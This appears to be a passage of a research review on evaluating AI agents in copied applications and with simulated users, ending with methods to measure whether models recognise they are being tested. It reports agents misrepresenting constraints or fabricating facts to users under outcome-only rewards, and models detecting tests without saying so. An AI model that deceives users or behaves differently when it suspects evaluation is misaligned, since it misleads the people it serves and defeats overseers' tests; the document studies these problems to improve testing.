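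*WebHarbor* has a better-controlled comparison. Its agent was trained in copies of sites, starting from the same partly trained model and using the same training method as OpenWebRL, an agent that other researchers had trained on live sites. The *WebHarbor* agent completed 81.2% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, compared with 74.1% for OpenWebRL. None of those 15 sites was in the *WebHarbor* agent's training set. Skills learned in copies don't always transfer, however, as MintAct's drop on real desktop software showed.

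If an agent trained in a copy of an application improves in the original, the practice taught it something useful, but its score in the copy may still not predict its score in the original. Similarly, a driving simulator can teach people to steer even if they all drive better in it than on the road.

### Rescheduling a meeting

Suppose a tester sets the clock of a synthetic calendar to Monday 8 June 2026. The user, Dana, asks the agent, "Move Thursday's budget review with Priya to Friday at 11." The database starts with these records:

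| Event | Time | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 41: Budget review | Thursday, 14:00–15:00 | Dana, Priya |
| 42: Budget review prep | Thursday, 13:00–13:30 | Dana |
| 43: Client call | Friday, 10:00–11:00 | Dana |
| 44: Team lunch | Friday, 12:00–13:00 | Dana, Priya |

The agent can search for, open, create, edit and delete events, and notify participants. Event 42 is similar to the correct event, so an agent that searches for "budget review" and edits the first result may change the wrong one.

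In the notation of *Echoverse*, D₀ is the starting database and D_T is the database when the agent stops. The task succeeds if the difference between them includes this change:

event 41: Thursday 14:00–15:00 → Friday 11:00–12:00, same participants

The checker compares the final database with the starting one because the correct state might have been there before the agent did anything. The comparison also detects when an agent creates a new meeting on Friday instead of moving the original, event 41.

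Suppose the agent moves event 41 correctly but also deletes event 42, Dana's preparation session. The agent passes under the rule in *Echoverse*, because it made the required change and the checker allows others. Pandya and colleagues chose this rule so that an agent wouldn't fail for, say, starring an email while marking it as read. The agent fails under Fara-1.5's rule, which requires the intended change "and nothing else". A tester could also list the records that must not change, which would protect event 42 without penalising harmless edits.

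Some mistakes get past both rules:

| What the agent does | Required change only | Required change and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the meeting and deletes event 42 | Passes | Fails |
| Moves it to 15:00, notifies Priya, then corrects it to 11:00 | Passes | Passes, if the database doesn't store notifications |
| Moves it correctly but tells Dana, falsely, that Priya has confirmed | Passes | Passes |

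A log of events would show the mistaken notification. *WebPageBench* (2026) grades agents from such a log, which its sites record as the agent works. To catch the false confirmation, a grader has to compare the agent's message with what the agent saw.

The last kind of mistake may be common. Arora, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, describe a simulated environment for customer-support agents at Uber. When they rewarded only the outcome, agents misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the rewarded sessions and fabricated information in about 3.8% of sessions, although the paper doesn't explain how they measured this. They now check the agent's claims against the tools' replies. They also compare the number of records before and after a session, which would catch the deletion of event 42 unless the agent also created another event.

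In both Microsoft projects, a language model makes the final comparison in the end-state check, so the check is not fully mechanical. In *Echoverse*, the model is given only the reference and either the answer or the changed rows. Comparing these is much easier than judging from screenshots whether a 50-step session succeeded, but graders can still disagree. On *WebHarbor*'s own test, GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of the tasks according to programmed checkers and 95.4% according to an agent acting as judge.

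### Live services and real documents

Having to build each application limits how many a tester can cover. C-World, the system by Xi and colleagues that injects faults between an agent and its tools, covers 204 applications through 5,571 tools. In its live mode, the tools call real services such as Gmail and GitHub, using dedicated accounts that contain no personal information. In its simulated mode, a language model writes the tools' replies, using a card for each category of tool, such as email or calendars, that describes typical responses and failures. This lets the model also imitate tools that don't exist yet.

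C-World grades the record of each session because it doesn't own the databases behind its live services and so can't compare complete copies of them from before and after. Programmed checks cover such things as the order of calls, and a panel of three language models judges the quality of the result. On 50 tasks with live services, nine models had overall scores ranging from 3.07 for GPT-4o mini to 5.87 for Gemini 3 Pro. Most models planned well but had trouble carrying out long plans.

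Xi and colleagues also trained models on 1,170 examples from C-World's tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on MCP-Universe, a separate test with real tools, rose from 4.4% to 15.3%, about the same as after training on 119,000 examples from another collection. An 8-billion-parameter model improved much less, from 6.4% to 8.9%.

*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from real documents. For each of 65 occupations, an agent searches the web for files such as spreadsheets or technical drawings. It then invents a situation around them, any other files the job needs, a request from a colleague, and a grading rubric, which has 42 criteria on average. In the invoice example, the agent being tested might receive a real company's published price list and an invented customer's order.

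To find contradictions, another agent attempts each task and a language model scores the result. For each criterion the result doesn't fully meet, the system decides whether the fault lies with the agent, the task or the rubric. It repairs faulty tasks and rubrics but never alters the real files. The average number of faults in the task or rubric fell from 2.58 to zero over three rounds, partly because the system discards any task that still has the same fault at that point. GLM-5.2 built the tasks, attempted them and ran the checks, so it could miss a contradiction at every stage.

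Zhu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of these tasks. Its pass rate on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers, rose from 13.4% to 25.2%. Its score on the main part of JobBench, which covers work that people want to delegate, rose from 15.0 to 25.2. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, produced the training sessions, so the gains reflect imitation of a stronger agent as well as any benefit from real documents.

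### What control costs

Agents are hard to test reliably on live sites. *WebHarbor*'s experiments covered two benchmarks that use live sites, and found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web and that site changes had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager out of date. The Fara team had to refresh expired tasks, run each test three times and retry sites that had blocked the agent. *WebHarbor*'s copies of sites reset in about seven seconds and give every agent the same starting records.

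The same control removes much of what makes real work difficult. Dana's actual calendar might contain eight years of repeating meetings, some with people who have left the company, and two entries for the same budget review. A database generated from one person's description is likely to be tidier. Testers can add duplicates and old records, but only the kinds they think of.

In a working copy of an application, other people also take no actions while the agent works. *Echoverse* fixes the date and the starting data so that a task is the same on every run. In a real office, a colleague might accept another meeting for Friday at 11 while the agent is still trying to schedule one with her at that time. A tester can script this by adding the colleague's appointment after the agent's third action, which keeps the test repeatable. The success condition then has to change too, because the agent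 should now ask the user what to do.

Real services are slower and less reliable than copies. Yuan and colleagues add pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to their sites because they think tests without them overstate how robust agents are. In C-World's live runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 always recovered in the turn after an injected timeout, while GPT-4o mini did so 42% of the time. A test in which every service responds would not show this difference. Some features are hard to copy, such as interactive maps and live price displays, which *WebHarbor* approximates or replaces with static versions.

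Resetting everything after each task removes the effects of long use. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world, cites the finding that most agent benchmarks clear the agent's state between tasks. These benchmarks therefore can't show whether what an agent has learned builds up or degrades over time. A calendar agent that misremembers a colleague's working hours could repeat the error for months, but if the environment resets after each task, the error can't carry over to the next one.

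A copy can also be harder than the original. *WebPageBench* removes brand names and replaces the authors and titles in its bookshop so that models can't rely on having memorised how a famous site works. This tests general skill more fairly, but in real use an agent would benefit from that memory.

### Comparing scores in copies and originals

Li and colleagues note in their survey that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, while fidelity has had much less study. The most direct evidence comes from *WebHarbor*, which compares four agents' scores on WebVoyager's live sites with their scores on its copies of the same sites:

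| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

The four agents rank in the same order on the live sites and the copies, which would happen by chance about once in 24 times. The copies are much less reliable for measuring the gaps between agents. Orchard-4B leads GPT-5.1 by 18.2 points on the live sites but by only 3.8 on the copies, so a tester using the copies would conclude that the two are nearly equal.

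*WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores to the absence of outdated content and blocked access. This is plausible because, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out, a failure on a live site can reflect the site's restrictions as well as the agent's limits. But the live score for Qwen3-VL-4B also appears in a table that excludes invalid trials, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA, so blocking probably doesn't explain that model's ten-point gain, and the copies may simply be easier than the live sites.

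C-World's rank correlation of 0.883 between simulated and live services is weaker evidence than it seems, because it matches the published scores only when the live ranking is based on the first turn. With overall live scores, the correlation is 0.60, which could plausibly be chance with nine models. GPT-5.2 ranks third in the simulation and first after one live turn, but seventh overall on live services, where it tended to stop early. The simulator therefore predicts first-turn performance much better than overall performance.

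Robotics researchers use paired trials, in which a robot attempts the same task in simulation and in reality. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few paired real ones. A simple version for software would estimate an agent's live success rate as:

r̂ = s_N + (r_n − s_n)

An agent's estimated success rate in the original application is s_N − (s_n − r_n), where s_N is its success rate on all *N* tasks in the copy, and s_n and r_n are its rates in the copy and the original on the *n* tasks attempted in both. Suppose an agent completes 84% of 1,000 tasks in the copy. On the 50 of these it also attempts in the original, it succeeds 86% of the time in the copy and 72% in the original. Its estimated success rate in the original is 84% − (86% − 72%) = 70%.

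Whether the other 950 tasks improve the estimate depends on ρ, the correlation between the agent's results on the same tasks in the copy and in the original. If results vary equally in both, with variance σ², and *N* is much larger than *n*, the variance of this estimate is about 2σ²(1 − ρ) / *n*. The variance using only the 50 live results is σ² / *n*, so the copy helps only if ρ is above 0.5. SureSim's tests also included a low-correlation case in which simulated runs added no precision. *WebHarbor*'s perfect ranking doesn't show what ρ is, because it compares agents rather than tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* recommends that every report state whether paired trials exist and how many there are.

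Testing an agent on both a copy and the original is easiest with public sites, where copies are least necessary. Fara-1.5's transfer test used public sites, but its six main applications imitate services behind a login, and Awadallah and colleagues report no scores on the original services. Testers might get those scores by using dedicated accounts like C-World's. For example, they could load Dana's invented events into a real calendar service and give the agent the same request there. The data would still be artificial, but the comparison would show whether the copied software changes the result.

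These comparisons all measure how well agents complete their tasks. None measures whether an agent is as likely to delete event 42, or to claim falsely that Priya has confirmed, in the copy as in the original. To predict such behaviour, a developer would need paired trials that count it separately from task completion.

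## Simulated users compared with people

Dana asked for her meeting to be moved and said nothing more, but real users answer questions, correct mistakes, change their minds and sometimes give up. Several research teams have checked whether the language models that play users in tests behave like people.

### How τ-bench simulates a customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test in which agents handle customer service for an invented shop (115 tasks) and airline (50 tasks). The agent has a written company policy and tools that read and change a database. The user simulator, originally GPT-4, has an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money.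 The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

The simulator sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. It must reveal its instruction gradually, invent nothing, and send a stop signal once the goal is met (Chen, 2026, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*). A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the facts the user asked for, such as the savings Mei wanted to compare.

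This check works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore revised each instruction until it specified every choice that could affect the database, including how the customer wants to pay. The simulated customer has exact goals and keeps talking until they are met, partly because the grading depends on it.

### Measuring reliability with pass^k

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass^k = pᵏ, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

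In practice the tester runs each task *n* times, counts the *c* successes, and averages this estimate over all tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successful ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* from all runs. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate for four attempts is 70 / 210 = 33%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fourth power would give 41%, but that method overestimates on average.

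Two agents with the same average can have very different reliability. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 80%, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^4 of 41%. GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, solved 61% of the retail tasks per attempt. With the same chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. Its actual pass^8 was just under 25%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Newer models show the same pattern. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use in products, Kimi-K3 solved 73.8% of tasks per attempt and 58.8% on all three attempts, where the same chance on every task would have given 40%.

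The simulated user also affects pass^k. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and the simulated user at temperature 1. Much of the difference between attempts therefore comes from how the simulated user words things. If people vary more than the simulated user does, pass^k will overstate the agent's reliability with them.

### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

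*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people recruited in the United States to play the customers in τ-bench. Three separate groups of people each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The simulators played the customers in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases, so any difference comes from the user.

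GPT-4o, a common choice of simulator, behaved quite unlike the participants:

| Share of the user's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain a politeness marker | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences and apologised for not knowing the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the participant in eight.

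The researchers combine such differences into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each part averages several measures. For a measure with value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the score is:

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's score for politeness is therefore 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100.

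The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty *b* and calculate a calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (share of tasks at level b) × |simulated success rate − human success rate|

The sixth part is the average error in the simulator's ratings of the agent (MAE), on a scale from 0 to 1. With D₁ to D₄ for the behavioural scores, the index is:

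USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6

The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

The index weights its parts equally, so the overall score can hide the part a tester needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks 28th of the 31 simulators, with an index of 60.3, but its calibration error is 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people. Its messages are very unlike a customer's, but the agent succeeds about as often with it as with people at each level of difficulty. GPT-3.5-turbo has a slightly higher index, 62.1, but a much larger calibration error, 0.339.

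Most general-purpose simulators overstated the agent's success rate. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode" because simulated customers volunteer information and stay patient when the agent makes mistakes. Real customers may be harder for the agent than the study's participants were. The researchers used a language model to screen out participants who played their part badly, and in a check of 51 conversations it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had judged acceptable. If the rejected participants were among the tersest or least cooperative, the screening made the human group more like the simulators.

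Simulated feedback was also too positive. The participants rated the agent after each conversation, and the researchers had models rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall performance. GPT-5.1 was also much more likely than people to say it would use the agent again, but slightly less likely to judge the task successful.

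People also disagreed with τ-bench's grader. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The grader may still have been right in some of these cases, because a customer may be happy with a refund that company policy forbids, and can't see whether the agent changed the right record. But developers can't tell from the database whether customers will be satisfied.

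### Different people, different errors

A simulator can also match some groups of people more closely than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% of attempts by Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulator's calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

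The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. That difference is as large as many of the differences between agents that such tests are meant to detect.

The simulator in this study underestimated the agent's success rate on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On the three hardest tasks, the agent failed in all five simulated runs but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On three tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with them. The underestimate is partly an effect of how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a 30% chance of success fails five times in a row about one time in six, so it would probably have succeeded on some of the hardest tasks in a sixth simulated run. Task selection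 can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although three tasks are a small sample.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of the failures with people. In most of the latter, the user had misunderstood, left something out or followed only part of the instruction. A developer who studies only simulated failures will therefore spend too much time on the agent's tool calls and too little on helping it cope with confused customers.

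### Customers who decide not to buy

In both of these studies, the researchers gave people their goals. Chen instead used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents seeking a partner for an adult child. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen tests whether simulated users make decisions as real ones do, regardless of how they write, and calls this decision fidelity.

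Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a chosen point, along with a profile of the customer, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then sorted the real and simulated messages into five stages, from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). The bias is the simulated stage minus the real one, so a positive number means the simulated customer was too interested:

| Simulator | Did not buy | Bought | Difference |
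|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with a customer profile | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek with a customer profile | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, also told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

The distortion was concentrated among people who did not buy. They resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but 13.5% of the simulated ones, and they were considering a purchase in 21.9% of real messages but 40.1% of simulated ones. One real customer wrote "Busy", while the simulated version asked, "How much?" The share of non-buyers about to pay was 4.3% in both cases, so the simulation did not produce extra sales.

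Chen treats any difference between the two groups as an error, but even a perfect simulator could produce one. Suppose that after identical conversations, half of the customers write "busy" and never pay, and the other half ask the price and do pay. A perfect simulator would write each reply half the time, because it can't tell from the conversation which kind of customer it is playing. Compared with the real messages, its replies would seem too interested for the non-buyers and too reluctant for the buyers.

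The third simulator in the table shows this pattern. Chen concludes that telling it that it could lose interest only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers. But the instruction may have worked better than Chen thinks, because it also reduced the average bias over both groups from +0.24 to −0.04, and the remaining difference could reflect intentions that the customers never revealed.

Another of Chen's results avoids this problem because it doesn't separate buyers from non-buyers. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers considered buying, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were almost equal, at 3.5% and 4.7%. A company that used this simulator to choose a sales agent would therefore overrate the agents that pitch most. The evidence comes from one service in one language, and no person checked the model's labels.

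### What a user who can't leave conceals

A simulated user who must pursue the goal to the end gives the agent unlimited chances to recover. Suppose agent A asks six unnecessary questions, agent B asks one, and 5% of real customers leave after each. A completes 90% of the requests from customers who stay, and B completes 85%:

| | Simulated users, who never leave | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 0.95⁶ × 90% = 66% |
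| Agent B | 85% | 0.95 × 85% = 81% |

The simulation gives a better score to the agent that would lose about a quarter of its customers before finishing. It also can't show whether an agent notices that someone is losing patience, passes them to a human colleague in time, or keeps pressing after a refusal. When an agent edits files, a user who leaves early can also end up with damaged code. The programmer with the failing invoice test might close the session with half the changes made, and a simulation that always runs to completion never checks the half-changed code.

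There is little direct evidence on how often this matters. The participants in the τ-bench studies had instructions to complete every request, so they had no reason of their own to give up. Even Chen's method can't measure silent departures, because each comparison uses a point where the real customer replied.

### Training a model to be a user

Simulators are too cooperative partly because companies train language models to be helpful assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the user's side of the conversation instead. They had GPT-4o summarise, in general terms, what the person wanted in each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. They then trained UserLM-8b to write the person's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to generate an end marker where the person had stopped writing.

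| | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Ends the conversation where the person did (F1 score) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Remains the user when the assistant asks it for the answer | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeps its goal when the assistant suggests another | 71% | 95% | – |

The F1 score accounts for both missed and premature endings, and a perfect score is 100. The best prompted assistant, GPT-4o mini, scored only 15.3, so the training helped the simulator stop at the right time.

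With UserLM-8b as the user, GPT-4o's success on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not have people attempt the same problems. UserLM-8b passed on about three-quarters of the information in its instructions, compared with about 85% when GPT-4o played the user. In 43.8% of cases, UserLM-8b also added requirements that were not in its instructions, such as a ban on a particular function. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the assistant's failures.

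UserLM-8b did poorly in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, with an index of 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and gave almost twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers per message as people did. It was trained on open-ended chats with loosely described goals, whereas τ-bench needs a customer who follows a detailed script. The other three models trained to imitate people also made the agent succeed less often than it did with the participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction-following, so a lower agent score doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

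### Profiles and prompts

Testers can instead tell an ordinary model what kind of person to play. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which extends τ-bench with varied personas and two more industries. To test whether user profiles help, Dou, Galley and colleagues (*SimulatorArena*, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents. They extracted a profile of the user from each conversation, including message length and how the person gave feedback. A simulator given that profile then attempted the same task.

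Profiles made the simulators much less wordy. In the mathematics conversations, people wrote 15.5 words per message, the basic simulator 89.5, and the simulator with a profile 23.5. The correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Each simulated mathematics conversation cost $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

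Some of that improvement may not carry over to new tests. A person who often objects may have been talking to a bad assistant, in which case their profile partly reflects that assistant's quality. A tester evaluating an unreleased agent has only profiles from conversations with older agents. The simulators also followed fewer of the instructions about how to interact as the profiles got longer.

Telling simulated users to be less cooperative has had mixed effects. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. Over 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and expressions of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

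When Seshadri and colleagues limited their simulator's politeness, its calibration improved for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but worsened for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a name and city from the participant's country improved the match with Indians, made little difference for Nigerians and worsened the match with Kenyans. Testers can't assume that a prompt that works for one group will work for another, or that a more lifelike tone will make the results more accurate.

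### Whether a biased simulator can still rank agents

Many developers only want to know which of two agents is better, as Nubank does when it screens new versions of its customer-service agent. A simulator that adds ten points to every score would serve them perfectly well. More generally, if agents A and B have real success rates r_A and r_B, and the simulator inflates them by b_A and b_B, it ranks a better agent B correctly when:

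r_B − r_A > b_A − b_B

In the example of the impatient customers, B's real lead is about 15 points, but the simulator inflates A's score by 20 points more than B's, so A scores higher in the simulation. The defence therefore depends on the bias being similar for all the agents, or at least varying less than their real performance. Chen's sales conversations are evidence against this, because the simulator's error was large after a pitch and almost absent after a neutral question. The bias would therefore be very different for two agents that differ in how hard they sell.

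SimulatorArena offers the most direct support for the defence, since people and simulators both rated nine assistants. Dou and colleagues calculated their main correlations over 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one level of difficulty or type of document. In the document task, people rated all the assistants about equally except for two weak ones, Phi-3 small and medium. If people and a simulator both ranked the six Phi-3 groups last, and the simulator ordered the other 21 at random, the expected correlation would be about 0.52, barely below the basic simulator's 0.55. The 0.70 with profiles suggests some ability to order the rest, but a developer comparing two good versions of an agent needs much finer distinctions.

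Neither τ-bench study can settle the matter, because the people in each study talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the five simulators they tried ranked in roughly the same order, but no people talked to this second agent.

A simulator is probably good enough to reject a clearly worse agent, provided the agents being compared treat users in similar ways. When the agents are closer in quality, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing them all in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the ranking holds. Those people should be free to give up, or the comparison will miss the customers an agent drives away.

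## Measuring how real a transcript looks

Recruiting people to check a simulated user is slow and expensive, and it covers only one part of the environment. Testers can check a whole session more cheaply by seeing whether a language model thinks the transcript is from a test. The common methods are to count how often the agent mentions a test, to ask a model whether a finished transcript came from a test, and to give a model a real and a synthetic transcript and ask which is real.

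### Counting the suspicions a model voices

Souly and colleagues used a second model to search for mentions of a possible test. They found them in 36.3% of their scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting, and in 17.1% for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They found none for GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning and could have missed some.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 would seem less aware of being tested than Opus 4.5 if judged only by its mentions. Its rate of unprompted mentions was 2.3%, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but when the institute asked afterwards, its detection rate was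 45.5%, up from 12.5%.

Heidari and colleagues found that the internal activity of six open-weight models separated benchmark prompts from real chats better than chance, but hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer.

Testers can also reduce how often models say they are being tested without making the test more convincing. Anthropic adjusted version 2.0 of Petri by hand to lower this count. More realistic scenarios would lower it, but it would also fall if models still recognised the tests and stopped mentioning it.

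### Asking about one transcript or two

Researchers can ask the model directly instead of relying on what it happens to mention. Souly and colleagues ask the model whether a finished session was an evaluation. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) ask the model for a rating from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real).

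Kissane and colleagues prefer a third measure, the realism win rate, which OpenAI also used to check its simulated tools. They pair one synthetic transcript with each of *N* real ones, tell a judge model that each pair contains one real and one synthetic transcript, and count how often it judges the synthetic one more realistic. As before, guessing would give 50%.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use another copy of the model under test as the judge. They consider the result close to an upper bound on the model's awareness of being tested, because a model in an actual test isn't told that it might be in one. With unmodified Petri, they measured win rates of 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

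The two bounds can be far apart. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned testing during these audits, yet it picked out the audit in about 99% of pairs. Some of that gap may come from reasoning the researchers couldn't read. The real transcripts also included ordinary WildChat conversations, which differ from Petri's scenarios in subject as well as in realism.

### What a judge's success or failure proves

Let *P* be the distribution of real transcripts and *Q* the distribution of synthetic ones. *Product testing with single-copy measurements* (2025) defines the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes *S*:

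d = max_S |P(S) − Q(S)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Now take a detector that labels every transcript in *S* as synthetic and everything else as real. With equal numbers of real and synthetic transcripts, its accuracy is:

½ Q(S) + ½ [1 − P(S)] = ½ + ½ [Q(S) − P(S)] ≤ (1 + d) / 2

The best possible detector has an accuracy of (1 + *d*) / 2, and most detectors do worse. In the invoice example, suppose 60% of the synthetic sessions have example.com addresses in the commit history and none of the real ones do. Then *d* is at least 0.6, and a judge that checks the addresses can be right 80% of the time. A judge that ignores commit histories may be right only 50% of the time on the same transcripts.

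A successful detection therefore proves that the distributions differ, apart from sampling error, but a failed one doesn't prove that they match. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses the same relationship to compare driving conditions, and notes that any particular classifier may not be the best one. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, show how to turn a classifier's results into a minimum value for *d* that holds with high probability, but no comparable method gives a maximum value when a judge fails.

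The realism win rate has a similar limit. If a judge gives each transcript a score for how test-like it is, the AUROC is the chance that a random synthetic transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half. A judge that scores two transcripts independently and picks the higher score makes exactly this comparison, so its accuracy on pairs equals its AUROC, and the win rate *W* is 1 − AUROC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves an upper bound on the AUROC of any detector, which *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of detection methods, writes as:

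AUROC ≤ ½ + d − d² / 2

If *d* is below 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC below 0.7. Solving for *d* gives the smallest distance that is compatible with a win rate of up to 50%:

d ≥ 1 − √(2W)

A win rate of 1% means *d* is at least 0.86, and a win rate of 10% means it is at least 0.55. A win rate of 50% means only that *d* is at least 0, which was already known.

A win rate well above 50% is also evidence that synthetic transcripts differ from real ones, because reversing the judge's answers would make it accurate. In one experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the synthetic transcript as the real one in 66% of pairs before a change to the audits and in 83% afterwards. The change helps a tester who wants Haiku not to suspect anything, but it also made the audits easier to tell apart from real use.

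Testers who want a stronger detector can train a classifier on some of the labelled transcripts and measure its accuracy on the rest, as *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes. The accuracy should be near 50% if the two kinds of transcript match. Unlike a prompted judge, the classifier can learn differences that nobody thought to look for. Testers can also compare whole batches. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if there is any difference at all, the distance between two batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. Some differences that appear only in batches won't matter for evaluation awareness, since the agent usually has only its own session to judge from, but they still matter to testers who want to forecast behaviour in use.

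### Benchmarks of the ability to recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first systematic benchmark of models' ability to recognise evaluations, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best of the nine frontier models had an AUROC of 0.83 overall, and the highest AUROC for agent sessions was 0.95. All nine models answered the same five questions, chosen by testing a larger set on GPT-4.1.

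*EvalDetectBench*, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, updates the transcripts and the questions. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each judge reads a transcript and answers up to five closed questions, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or from production. The judge's score for the transcript, P(eval), is the share of its answers that point to a test.

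| Judges, from older to newer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
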